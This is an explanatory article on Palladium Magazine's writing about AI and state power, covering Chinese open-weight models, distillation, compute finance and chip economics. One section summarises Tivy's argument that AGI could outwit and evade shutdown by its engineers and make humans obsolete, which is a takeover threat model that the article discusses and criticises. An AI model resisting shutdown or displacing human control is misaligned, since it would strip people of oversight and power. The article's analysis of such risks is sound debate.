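# Palladium Magazine on AI, State Capacity and Great-Power Competition

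## The magazine, its authors and its idea of a capable state

Palladium is an American magazine of long essays, interviews and foreign reporting on how societies govern themselves. Its editors work from San Francisco and call it non-partisan. Its tagline, "Governance Futurism", is their own term for the study of how people govern societies now and might govern them in future. The magazine has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, and AI became its most frequent subject in the summer of 2026. Most of its writers on AI write about how it affects the power of states: whether the United States can stay ahead of China, who will pay for the computers, and whether any government is competent to handle the technology.

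Wolf Tivy and Jonah Bennett, a former national-security journalist, founded the magazine in September 2018, according to Flux's biography of Bennett. Bennett was once its editor-in-chief. Samo Burja now holds that post, and the magazine lists Tivy as founder and editor-at-large. Burja also founded Bismarck Analysis, a research firm that manages the magazine's daily operations, editorial work and social media. The publisher is the American Governance Foundation Inc., a charity funded by readers' donations, philanthropic grants and, for 2026, a large gift from a sponsor called Pardon. In November 2022 the writer Tanner Greer announced in Palladium that the foundation was launching a Center for Strategic Translation to help American decision makers understand China.

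New essays appear on the website about once a week, free and without advertising. The quarterly print edition goes only to members, who pay at least $60 a month. According to Palladium's *Why We Launched the Print Renaissance* (2025), the first issue, *Governance Futurism*, came out in spring 2021, and the editors had produced nineteen by late 2025. Each issue has a single theme, such as religion, space or AI. The essays carry their authors' names, and the authors often contradict one another.

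### State capacity before AI

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its legal powers. A health ministry may have the legal right to trace infected people but lack the staff, data and laboratories to do it. The 2020 pandemic was an obvious test case for the magazine's writers.

Stephen Pimentel's essay *Effective Pandemic Response Is Not About Preparation* appeared in Palladium on 1 April 2020. According to its published summary, talk of an unprepared America often served "parasitic interests seeking bigger budgets", and the country lacked the competence that East Asian governments had. Figures from outside the magazine support the claim about competence. *Incapacitated*, a report from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, blames failures of testing, tracing and supported isolation for the vast majority of the nearly 350,000 confirmed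 American deaths in 2020. South Korea and Australia each had just over 900 deaths, and Taiwan had seven. But competence is harder to separate from preparation than Pimentel suggests. Taiwan and South Korea had both rebuilt their public health systems after earlier epidemics, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2015, and a testing system that works when an epidemic arrives is largely the result of preparation.

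Ten days later Ash Milton, a contributing editor, offered something closer to a theory in Palladium's *Only the State Can Succeed at Decentralization* (2020). Milton argued that the state and the market, or the capital and the provinces, are good at different things, and that Americans are mistaken to treat them as rivals for a fixed quantity of power. A centre can coordinate many people and act at scale, while local governments and firms can experiment and know things that no ministry knows. Left alone, the centre goes on applying a remedy after conditions have changed, and local actors run into problems too large for them. Milton concluded that decentralisation works best when a strong centre grants the freedom to experiment and then adopts what succeeds.

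The evidence is historical and comparative. China's leaders opened special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, to try out markets and learn from Hong Kong without committing the whole country to the experiment. Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, worked with g0v, a community of volunteer programmers who helped build tools showing which shops still had face masks. Officials linked national health insurance records to customs and immigration records, which only they could do. In the same weeks, American manufacturers who wanted to make virus tests first needed an emergency authorisation. Milton proposed that Washington rebuild its own competence and bypass the agencies in between to deal directly with whichever cities and states could get things done.

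China kept its lockdown regime until December 2022, long after most countries had ended theirs. That fits the picture of a state that keeps upgrading itself less well than it fits Milton's own warning that the Communist Party's fear of disorder limits its openness to novelty. The concept of a capable state can also become circular. If we call a state capable because it succeeded, we cannot then explain the success by its capacity. Milton's Palladium essay mostly avoids this problem by naming mechanisms that one could look for in advance, such as whether officials notice local successes and have the means to spread them.

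By the end of that year, Tivy and Pimentel had applied the idea to great-power competition. In *American Reform Is the Only Answer to China*, they argued that the biggest threat to America's world order was the country's own "deepening dysfunction", according to the summary on Palladium's Stephen Pimentel page, and called for a strategy that went beyond containing China.

### AI in the magazine, 2019 to 2026

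The magazine had begun covering AI a little earlier. In an early episode of the Palladium podcast, from 2019, Bennett and Tivy interviewed Nick Cassimatis, a former professor of AI, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do every cognitive task people can. In July of that year Tivy talked at length with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has invested in AI and paid for research on its dangers. Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019), which records their conversation, introduced compute as a theme that runs through the later essays. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Tallinn pointed out that a regulator can hardly tell what a processor is running, but can count processors and measure the energy they draw, even by satellite. He therefore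 said that governments should prepare to control compute as they control nuclear materials, though he did not ask them to start at once.

Tivy then connected AI to the magazine's older subject. Tivy said the state might one day have to take over the development of AI, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, or stop it, and would need "state capacity and strategic capacity" to do either. Tallinn replied dryly, "to the degree that you trust government entities."

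That reservation bears on the podcast of 3 April 2020 with Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI market-research firm Emerj. Palladium's (2020) summary calls AI a coming "superweapon for totalitarian social and geopolitical control" and adds the long-term problem of "species dominance", or whether humans stay on top. It gives the thesis without the reasoning behind it. The two fears make opposite demands on government, because a capable state is the thing to fear if a regime uses AI to control its people, but may be the only body able to stop a machine that nobody controls. Tallinn came back that June for Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* (2020).

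The plainest statement of the second fear came from one of the founders. Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, argued that AGI would "probably kill us all". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is a mechanism, so engineers can in principle write a program for it.
2. Most of the engineering already exists, and what is missing is a few key ideas, which might arrive tomorrow or in twenty years.
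3. Machines with general intelligence could staff mines and factories and build their own replacements, with no need of human labour.
4. Engineers normally make a technology safe by switching it off after each failure and trying again, but they cannot switch off something that outwits them.
5. Classes that no longer do the work eventually lose their power, whatever the law promises them, and human beings would be such a class.

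Tivy added to this the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This would speed up the process, but the argument does not depend on speed.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Tivy says only that alignment, the attempt to give machines goals that are reliably good for people, "may just be impossible", yet concludes that advanced AGI makes human obsolescence unavoidable under any reasonable assumptions. This leaves open the possibility that alignment works, and a machine whose goal really was human flourishing would have no reason to phase people out. The conclusion therefore also requires that no such arrangement could last. Tivy supports that claim mainly with history, chiefly the way the bureaucracies that won the world wars became the new regimes afterwards. Tivy observes that the danger persists only while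 the "political regime continues to allow it", so the remedy is political and depends on a government able to enforce a refusal.

In 2023 the editors published a founder's argument for extinction risk, but they did not adopt it. Introducing *Silicon Nemesis*, that winter's print issue, Palladium (2023) reported that some experts expected a runaway intelligence explosion and others a golden age, without saying which it thought right; "only time will tell", it wrote. In the same issue, Milton advised readers not to trust the AI hype, and Miya Perry called the central idea of AI safety "psychologically incoherent". A further essay by Tivy, *God Hates Singletons*, argued that nobody can align AI because agency is inherently unstable. The editors did commit to one view, that the science was the less interesting part of the subject and the real questions concerned human nature, knowledge and "our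 cosmic destiny".

Palladium published sixteen essays between January and mid-April 2025, two of them about AI. Omar Shams proposed putting computers on the Moon, and Ben Landau-Taylor attacked the strategy of those who want to slow AI down. Of the sixteen essays on the magazine's front page from 20 July to 30 October 2026, nine deal with AI or the computing behind it. Daniel Painter writes about the missing market between American capital and compute, and Charles Rosenbauer about a shortage of ideas for using computers. Three essays are about China. Daniel Francis fears that cheap Chinese models will ruin American labs, Farrell Gregory asks why American AI forecasters misread the country, and Max Bessler thinks those models could deprive Washington of a tool of economic coercion. Gavin Morrison wants better measurements of AI systems that work in groups. The remaining three, by Stephanie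 Wakefield, Evan Zimmerman and Garrett W. Ennis, are about fear, freedom and the self.

### Who the authors are

Several of these people make their living from the industry they write about. Palladium discloses in a note printed with Francis's essay that Francis is chief executive of Abel Police, which sells AI to law enforcement, and previously worked as an engineer at the social network X and a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a Washington think tank. Francis also says that Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose views the essay discusses, is a former Mercatus colleague. Zimmerman co-founded Edge, a start-up building an AI assistant for intellectual property, and runs a venture capital firm. Rosenbauer founded a computing company. Landau-Taylor has worked at Bismarck Analysis, the firm that manages the magazine.

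A commercial interest does not make an argument wrong, and it is not always obvious which view the interest favors. A company that builds products on other people's models would ordinarily benefit from cheap ones, from China or anywhere else, but Francis treats them as a threat. People at a company that sells to the police, however, may naturally think of government as a customer for AI.

### How companies make, sell and copy a model

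The dispute over China and money depends on a few facts about how AI models work. A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Inference is running the finished model for its users. A company pays for training before the model has any customers, and its inference bill grows with every question they ask. Francis writes in Palladium that research and training can take more than half of major labs' compute spending, with inference making up the rest.

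Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models, generally keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and charge for access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and a firm that offers it to customers pays only for inference. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back. Magazine writers often call such models "open-source", a looser term, since a lab can publish its weights and keep its training data and methods secret.

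Distillation is a way to copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model on the pairs, all for a fraction of the cost of developing the original. Francis reports that distillation is a leading but unproven explanation for how Chinese labs, with less money and fewer advanced chips, have come so close to American ones. If it is correct, frontier labs have a problem, because every answer they sell can also help train a competitor's model.

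## Whether cheap Chinese AI models threaten American power

Francis (2026), in *American AI May Not Survive Chinese Open-Source*, argues that distillation threatens American military power as well as the labs' income, because the armed forces rely on AI from companies that depend on civilian customers for revenue. Palladium published the essay on 19 August. Earlier that summer, American officials had restricted an American model because they considered it too dangerous, and a Chinese company had then given away one nearly as good.

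### Fable 5, Kimi K3 and the open-weights dispute

Anthropic's Fable is a version of its Mythos model with reduced capabilities. The company offered Mythos only to the government and selected cybersecurity customers because it feared attackers would use the model as a weapon. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The Wrong Lever*, a newsletter essay, officials gave the company ninety minutes to comply, and it took both models offline. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations calls this the first time Washington had placed export controls on a frontier model rather than the chips it runs on. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

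The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Francis goes further, saying that K3 performed about as well as Fable on benchmarks. Francis also places K3's release "just a week" after Fable's return, but Moonshot announced K3 sixteen days after the order ended and published the weights eleven days after that.

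Members of the Trump administration responded with accusations of theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 using Anthropic's models and export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Officials also considered banning Chinese models from government systems and adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

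*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, reports that 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later. It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed concerns about the models and said that people should use excellent open models.

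### Francis's argument

Francis starts with military use. American forces have used language models to choose targets in Iran, and the essay reports a 2,660 percent increase in Cyber Command's AI budget in a single year, although the headline of the article it links to describes a request for that increase. AI also speeds up research in every other field, so Francis expects the country with the best AI to build the best ships, aircraft and drones.

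The atomic bomb and stealth aircraft gave their owners only temporary leads. Recursive self-improvement might make AI an exception, since a country whose models produce better models would keep pulling further ahead. Francis thinks the first country to automate AI research might permanently hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. If so, it is "an almost comical mistake of history" that private investors finance the technology to sell help with programming and recipes.

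Chinese labs can upset this arrangement by distilling American models and giving away the results. Customers switch to the cheap copies, American labs lose their reason to invest in new models, and the armed forces lose their lead. Francis considers a remedy that Dean Ball of OpenAI had said the administration might want to try, a "soft ban" that would use regulatory uncertainty to scare large companies away from foreign open-weight models. This would protect American labs' sales, but Chinese labs could still distil the American models on the market.

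Francis therefore prefers a subsidy. The government would guarantee or directly finance training runs. It and its partners would keep the full models, and the public would get "heavily neutered" ones. As AI took over more of the research, commercial models would mostly stagnate, and the government would end up paying for all further training. Francis sees public fear of AI as a reason to expect voters to accept this arrangement, while other writers treat it as a reason to slow development.

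Francis concedes that none of this may be necessary. The labs' valuations were approaching $1 trillion, and customers might stay with American models because they like them.

### What a lab has to charge

Simple arithmetic can illustrate the economic part of the argument. If a lab spends a share *s* of its compute costs on research and training, it spends the remaining 1 − *s* on serving customers. To break even on compute, it must charge 1/(1 − *s*) times its serving cost, while a firm offering an open-weight model has to recover only the serving cost. The figures below are invented.

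| Invented lab | Research and training | Serving | Break-even price per $1 of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 50% | $50 million | $50 million | $2.00 |
| *s* = 60% | $60 million | $40 million | $2.50 |
| The 60% lab after its sales double | $60 million | $80 million | $1.75 |
| The 60% lab after its sales halve | $60 million | $20 million | $4.00 |

The lower half of the table matters most for Francis's case. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so *s* falls as a lab grows and rises as it shrinks. A lab that is losing customers has to charge the remaining ones more, just when they can switch to a cheaper product. But in a fast-growing market, a lab can lose market share and still grow, which lowers *s*.

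Better quality can also justify a higher price. Suppose the lab charges $2.50 for each attempt at a task and succeeds nine times in ten, while the open model costs $1 and succeeds six times in ten. Each success then costs $2.78 from the lab and $1.67 from the open model. If an employee also has to spend $3 worth of time checking each attempt, each success costs $6.11 from the lab and $6.67 from the open model, so the lab's model is cheaper overall. This is presumably why a company might pay heavily for the best programming model and use a cheap one to sort its email.

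Cheaper serving only partly offsets the cost of training. If the 60% lab halved its serving bill to $20 million while its competitor still paid $40 million for the same work, the lab would still have to charge twice as much. It would need to collect $80 million, including $60 million for training, while the competitor would need only $40 million.

To support the estimate that *s* can exceed 50%, Francis links to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI about one company, OpenAI. Even if OpenAI's share is typical, it explains only part of the price difference. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Training costs alone would produce a tenfold gap only if *s* were 90%. If *s* is 60%, the rest of the gap must come from other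 factors, such as smaller models, state support or lower profit margins. The formula also leaves out salaries and assumes that today's customers pay for today's research, although investors have been paying much of the cost.

### Whether customers are leaving

Some customers have switched to Chinese models. TechCentral.ie reports that the chief executive of the AI start-up Lindy moved all of its traffic to the Chinese lab DeepSeek to cut costs. *The Revocable License*, another newsletter essay, cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to competing models. By early 2026, Chinese models accounted for 61% of the tokens (fragments of text) consumed among the top ten models there. But developers use OpenRouter because they want to switch easily between models, so they are the people most likely to pick a cheap one. A bank that contracts directly with Anthropic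 would not appear in the data.

The American labs' revenue had meanwhile grown faster than forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September.

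These numbers are evidence against the idea that Chinese competition was already ruining the labs when Francis wrote. They are weaker evidence about K3, since Moonshot published its weights only at the end of July. User counts also don't measure how many customers pay, and revenue can rise while profit margins fall, which matters because Francis's argument depends on whether the labs can cover their costs. Still, growth this large spreads training costs over many more sales, as in the third row of the table.

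The industry letter also gives some reason to doubt Francis's argument. OpenAI and Google stand to lose the business that Francis wants to protect, yet both asked Washington not to restrict the competing models. They may have feared a precedent, since a proposal to restrict American developers' own open-weight releases was also in circulation, as Just Security notes in another article. But if they had expected K3 to destroy them, they would probably have welcomed some protection.

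### Distillation and China's intentions

The Just Security article that Francis links to says that disclosures in February 2026 documented distillation on an industrial scale. It quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. A contributor to CEPA argues that the success of two Chinese frontier labs shows that Chinese researchers are talented, whatever the mix of distillation, new designs and engineering skill behind K3. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that labs now make much of their progress through more efficient algorithms and model designs, which reduces their dependence on the most powerful chips.

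Francis's remedy, withholding the best American models, will slow Chinese labs down if they mainly copy. If they mainly do their own engineering, American labs would give up sales to the public and gain little protection. Kratsios's allegation about K3 does not settle which is true, since a lab can distil another company's model and still do a great deal of original work.

Francis describes the Chinese strategy as brilliant "if one models China as a homogeneous and rational actor". Some evidence supports this reading. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI. Low prices and open weights attract users, whose use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users. By March developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Di, in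 *China's AI Strategy*, urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. But this is a scholar's recommendation, and Di would have less reason to make it if Beijing were already carrying out such a plan.

A commercial explanation fits the same facts. A company that trails the leaders and cannot easily charge for its model may give it away and sell something else. Sharma says Chinese firms give away the weights and then sell the cloud services and equipment around them, which he compares to the telecoms company Huawei's earlier expansion abroad. Francis replies that the damage to American labs is the same whatever the motive. That is right in the short run, but motive affects how long the damage lasts. A state trying to destroy a foreign industry might fund free models indefinitely, while a company would stop publishing its weights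 once it could make more money by keeping them.

The export controls that China's commerce ministry published in draft on 16 October fit neither picture neatly. In July, Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, took reports of the coming controls as a sign that China would guard its best models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

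So the draft would leave the flow of free models mostly intact while giving officials legal power to reduce it. That is hard to reconcile with an all-out campaign to bankrupt American labs, though a patient planner might want this kind of control. An American company that builds on Chinese models could therefore keep the version it has downloaded but could not count on getting the next one.

### Whether a lead could become permanent

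Even a large lead from recursive self-improvement need not be permanent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American labs are three months ahead when they automate their research, and that automation makes progress ten times faster. By the time Chinese labs automate theirs three months later, American labs will have made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old speed. Both sides would then move at the new speed. American models would remain far better, but Chinese labs would reach each level three months after American labs did.

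To make the lead permanent, the United States would have to use those three months to stop China's progress. The essay's strongest claim depends on this step, which is also its least developed. Francis suggests in one sentence that the leader's cyber weapons could disrupt other states' ability to train models. This would mean attacking the computing industry of a nuclear power, and Francis does not discuss how China might respond.

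The Asia Society article also questions the premise, arguing that AI models are becoming a commodity. It notes that the most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. When good models are cheap and plentiful, the country that uses them most widely has the advantage. This evidence comes from before anyone had automated AI research, so it cannot refute a prediction about what would happen afterwards. But it suggests that a state could lose a good deal by keeping its best models from its own firms.

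In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits export controls on chips with defending the democracies' lead in compute. If that is right, the American lead depends less directly on keeping customers than Francis supposes. But the labs buy compute with money from customers and investors, so a long loss of sales would eventually reduce how much they can buy.

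Apart from the general case against rescuing private firms, the proposed subsidy would speed up the loss of customers that it is meant to offset. Weaker public models would earn less and be easier for open-weight models to match. Francis accepts this outcome and expects the government to become the only buyer. The plan would then preserve the military's access to AI but sacrifice the commercial industry. A commentary in Lawfare rejects the plan's assumption that America can keep most of the economic gains from AI by reserving the best models for itself.

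### Cheap models and economic coercion

According to Palladium's summary of Max Bessler's 30 October essay, *The Limits of AI as an Economic Weapon*, a market divided between premium American models and cheap Chinese open-weight ones could deprive the United States of one of its best tools for economic coercion. The summary does not include the reasoning behind this conclusion.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abe Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of centralised systems to coerce others. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, gives the example of Washington's use of SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments. Closed AI models are centralised in the same way, since every request passes through the developer's computers. The June 2026 order showed that the Commerce Department could cut off the whole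 world's access within hours.

The threat of being cut off from an American model is weaker if a country can replace it with a free one that does most of the same work, because the country would lose only what the American model does better. Washington has no comparable control over a model that people have already downloaded. Chatham House also considers AI export controls a poor bargaining chip, and compares them to bans on the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers reportedly helped buyers evade.

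America's allies have the same alternatives. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts complain Washington decides on access to advanced models as it goes along and pays too little attention to China's spread of open models abroad. A government that saw Fable 5 disappear in June has reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve. Restricting access therefore becomes less effective with each use, because it encourages other countries to prepare for the next restriction.

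Bessler's conclusion also creates a problem for Francis. If Washington kept the strongest models for the government and its partners, it could not threaten to withdraw them from other countries, and would lose most of the leverage it still had despite Chinese competition. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a middle course in which countries would get different versions of the same American system. This would preserve some influence over countries that need the best models, for example to defend their networks, but very little over those satisfied with a cheap one.

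### How American forecasters read China

Francis interprets free Chinese models as a move in a race towards decisive strategic advantage. Farrell Gregory's *Rationalism and Divergent Sinomodernity*, published on 6 October, covers a subject close to the question of whether Chinese leaders are running that race. Palladium summarises it with a single question: why do Americans who forecast AI capabilities misread China? Gregory studies industrial strategy and Chinese technology at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The "rationalism" in the title presumably refers to the movement around LessWrong, an internet forum about clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. Many AI forecasters come from that movement.

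Gregory had given a partial answer in May, in a different article for American Affairs. Americans, Gregory argued, judge the race by benchmark scores, data centre size and predicted dates for AGI, and rarely by the measures the Chinese emphasise. On this view, a forecaster can predict every benchmark score correctly and still misunderstand what China is trying to do.

LessWrong users examined their failed forecasts in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, subtitled "A Case Study in Failed Rationality". One contributor to the discussion defended part of the earlier scepticism, arguing that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were impressive but had not advanced the absolute frontier, though they might have advanced what a lab could achieve at a given cost. The contributor added that the models did not prove "China" was racing to build AGI, and that in the United States only some companies were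 doing so, not the country itself.

The two diagnoses overlap but differ. Forecasters who underrated Chinese engineers can raise their estimates, and some had done so before K3 appeared. In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters expected, on average, an open model with Mythos-level abilities by mid-December, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. Raising estimates would not resolve Gregory's complaint in American Affairs, which is about what Americans choose to measure.

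The contributor's distinction between the absolute frontier and the frontier at a given cost helps in judging Francis's argument. A Chinese lab can take customers from Anthropic by making good models cheaply, even if nobody in Beijing has a plan for AGI. The commercial threat therefore depends on much weaker assumptions about China than the military one, which requires someone to reach recursive self-improvement first and then use it to stop everyone else from following.

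## Who should pay for computing power

Morgan Stanley expects the world to spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028. The largest technology companies can pay for roughly half of that, so other investors would have to provide the remaining $1.5 trillion or so. Daniel Painter, an executive at a firm that studies the economics of compute, cites these figures in *Wiring Capital to Compute*, which Palladium published on 20 July 2026. Francis wants the government to pay for training runs, but Painter thinks American investors already have enough money and lack a good way to lend it. He wants a "bankable buildout, not a nationalized one".

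### The market that Painter says is missing

Painter's main example is a half-finished campus in Abilene, Texas. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend $500 billion over four years. Abilene was meant to be the flagship, with 1.2 gigawatts of power, enough for about a million homes, and an expansion of almost another gigawatt to follow. The developer, Crusoe, borrowed $7.1 billion for the second phase on top of an earlier $2.3 billion. Then OpenAI revised its forecast of how much compute it would need, and OpenAI and Oracle abandoned the expansion. The original campus is running but may not have full power until mid-2027.

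Companies ordinarily borrow for something this big in one of two ways. In corporate finance, a company borrows against everything it owns and expects to earn. In project finance, it puts one asset, such as a toll road, into a separate entity, and the lenders can claim only what that asset earns. Lenders accept this for a power plant because the plant runs for decades and a dependable buyer, such as a city, has agreed to take the electricity. A data centre is harder to lend against. The building and substation may last for decades, but each new generation of chips cuts the value of the previous one. A data centre also often has a single large tenant, which at Abilene was a young, unprofitable company with unstable forecasts.

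Painter says that investors have only fragments of the market they need, which they improvise deal by deal. A complete one would work roughly as follows:

1. Tenants sign standard contracts that fix in advance what they owe if they leave early.
2. Lenders finance the building with long loans and the chips with loans that borrowers repay quickly.
3. Rating agencies assess the loans by methods designed for data centres.
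4. Banks bundle the loans, including those for unfinished sites, and sell slices of differing risk to pension funds and insurers.
5. If a tenant leaves, a resale market finds another, and insurance covers the loss in the meantime.

This example uses invented figures to show what separate loans would change. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $4 billion pays for a building and power equipment that last twenty years and $6 billion pays for chips that last five. Each asset loses value evenly over its life, and the borrower repays the principal in equal instalments. The table leaves out interest.

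| | One 15-year loan | Separate 20-year and 5-year loans |
|---|---|---|
| Principal due each year at first | $0.67 billion | $1.40 billion |
| Debt left after five years | $6.67 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Value of what remains | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Lenders' loss if the tenant then leaves | $3.67 billion | none |

Separate loans protect the lenders, but someone has to repay more than twice as much principal in the early years. Painter's market would price short-lived chips properly, but it wouldn't help anyone afford them.

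Insurance also has limits. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down together, but most American data centres depend on a handful of companies, so many could fail at once. Microsoft, for example, provided about 62 percent of the revenue of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, in the year before CoreWeave sold shares to the public. Painter acknowledges the problem and compares current deals to the ones before 2008 that seemed to spread risk while concentrating it. Selling slices of data-centre debt to pension funds could repeat that mistake. Painter replies that the funds already carry the risk, because the biggest technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500 share index, and that they currently have no way to price it.

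Painter is vague about the government's role and names no law, agency or programme. The model is the nineteenth-century railways, for which the state supplied land grants and charters while investors developed standard bonds, ratings and company reports. Painter also draws a comparison with mortgages, which suggests a larger role for government. American investors came to treat home loans as interchangeable largely because federal agencies insured them from 1934 and later guaranteed bundles of them. If compute followed that path, taxpayers would bear much of the risk that Painter wants markets to price.

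Painter describes the Chinese alternative much more specifically. Beijing plans to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national grid of AI data centres, with land from provincial governments and credit from state banks. Under a programme that began in 2022, developers announced more than 500 projects but had completed only 150 by the end of 2024. Chinese publications reported that about 80 percent of the new capacity was idle, and operators in Zhengzhou gave away computing vouchers to attract users. Beijing now sets minimum rates of use and requires purchase commitments before construction starts. So planners and lenders both face a shortage of reliable tenants, which better financing can't solve.

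### Whether there are enough uses for compute

Charles Rosenbauer doubts that there will be enough of them. In *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation*, which Palladium published eleven days after Painter's essay, he argues that the scarce resource is ideas for using computers. A cheap laptop can do trillions of calculations a second, but its owner mostly uses it to display text and video. Video games paid for better graphics chips for decades, but players no longer gain much from more realistic pictures.

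This matters because of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. Rosenbauer stresses that Gordon Moore considered it a result of economics rather than physics. Each generation of chips costs more to develop, so it needs a bigger market. One cost is the masks, the stencils through which a factory prints circuits onto silicon. The table gives Rosenbauer's figures for the price of a chip's masks at three stages of manufacturing technology, where fewer nanometres means newer. The last two columns divide that price by the number of chips sold.

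| Process | Masks | Cost per chip, 10,000 sold | Cost per chip, 1 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | $1 million | $100 | $1 |
| 7 nanometres | $10 million | $1,000 | $10 |
| 3 nanometres | $40 million | $4,000 | $40 |

A mask cost of $40 per chip matters little to a company that sells millions of AI chips, but $4,000 per chip could ruin a start-up. Mask prices therefore better explain why small designers are disappearing than why progress would stop.

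Rosenbauer bases this argument on the cost of chip factories. A plant cost a few billion dollars ten years ago, and the largest campuses now cost hundreds of billions, though this comparison exaggerates the rise because a campus can contain several plants. Dozens of companies once made the most advanced chips, but Rosenbauer counts only TSMC and Samsung today. If sales stop growing as fast as the cost of the next factory, nobody will build it, and Moore's Law will end even if physics would allow it to continue.

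Rosenbauer concedes that language models are the first consumer product in decades with no visible limit to the hardware they can use. He also says inference now takes more compute than training, whereas Francis thinks research and training together can take the larger share. The difference matters here because inference meets current demand, while training is a bet on future demand.

### Revenue and share prices in 2026

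People found many uses for AI in 2026. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, compared with $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). Revenue rose 45 percent from the previous quarter, according to Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026). The company's nine-month total implies that revenue had grown by roughly 150 percent in the second quarter, so growth slowed sharply in the third.

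Costs were also rising. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Its net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104.04 billion, but most of that presumably came from accounting items outside its ordinary business, since it had recently been making an operating profit.

OpenAI was doing worse. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Adding four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives about $118 billion a year for the two labs, or 4 percent of the $2.9 trillion that Morgan Stanley expects the world to spend on data centres. That gap is large enough to explain why investors were nervous, although many other companies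 will use those data centres and Anthropic's revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year.

Chip shares fell so far in November that by the 20th the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had lost all its gains for the year, according to a German market report, *Nasdaq 100* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) reports that on 5 November Nvidia fell 9.26 percent, and AMD and Micron more than 17 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links that day's fall to the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Such limits would reduce chip sales however much people wanted AI, so the fall is poor evidence for Rosenbauer.

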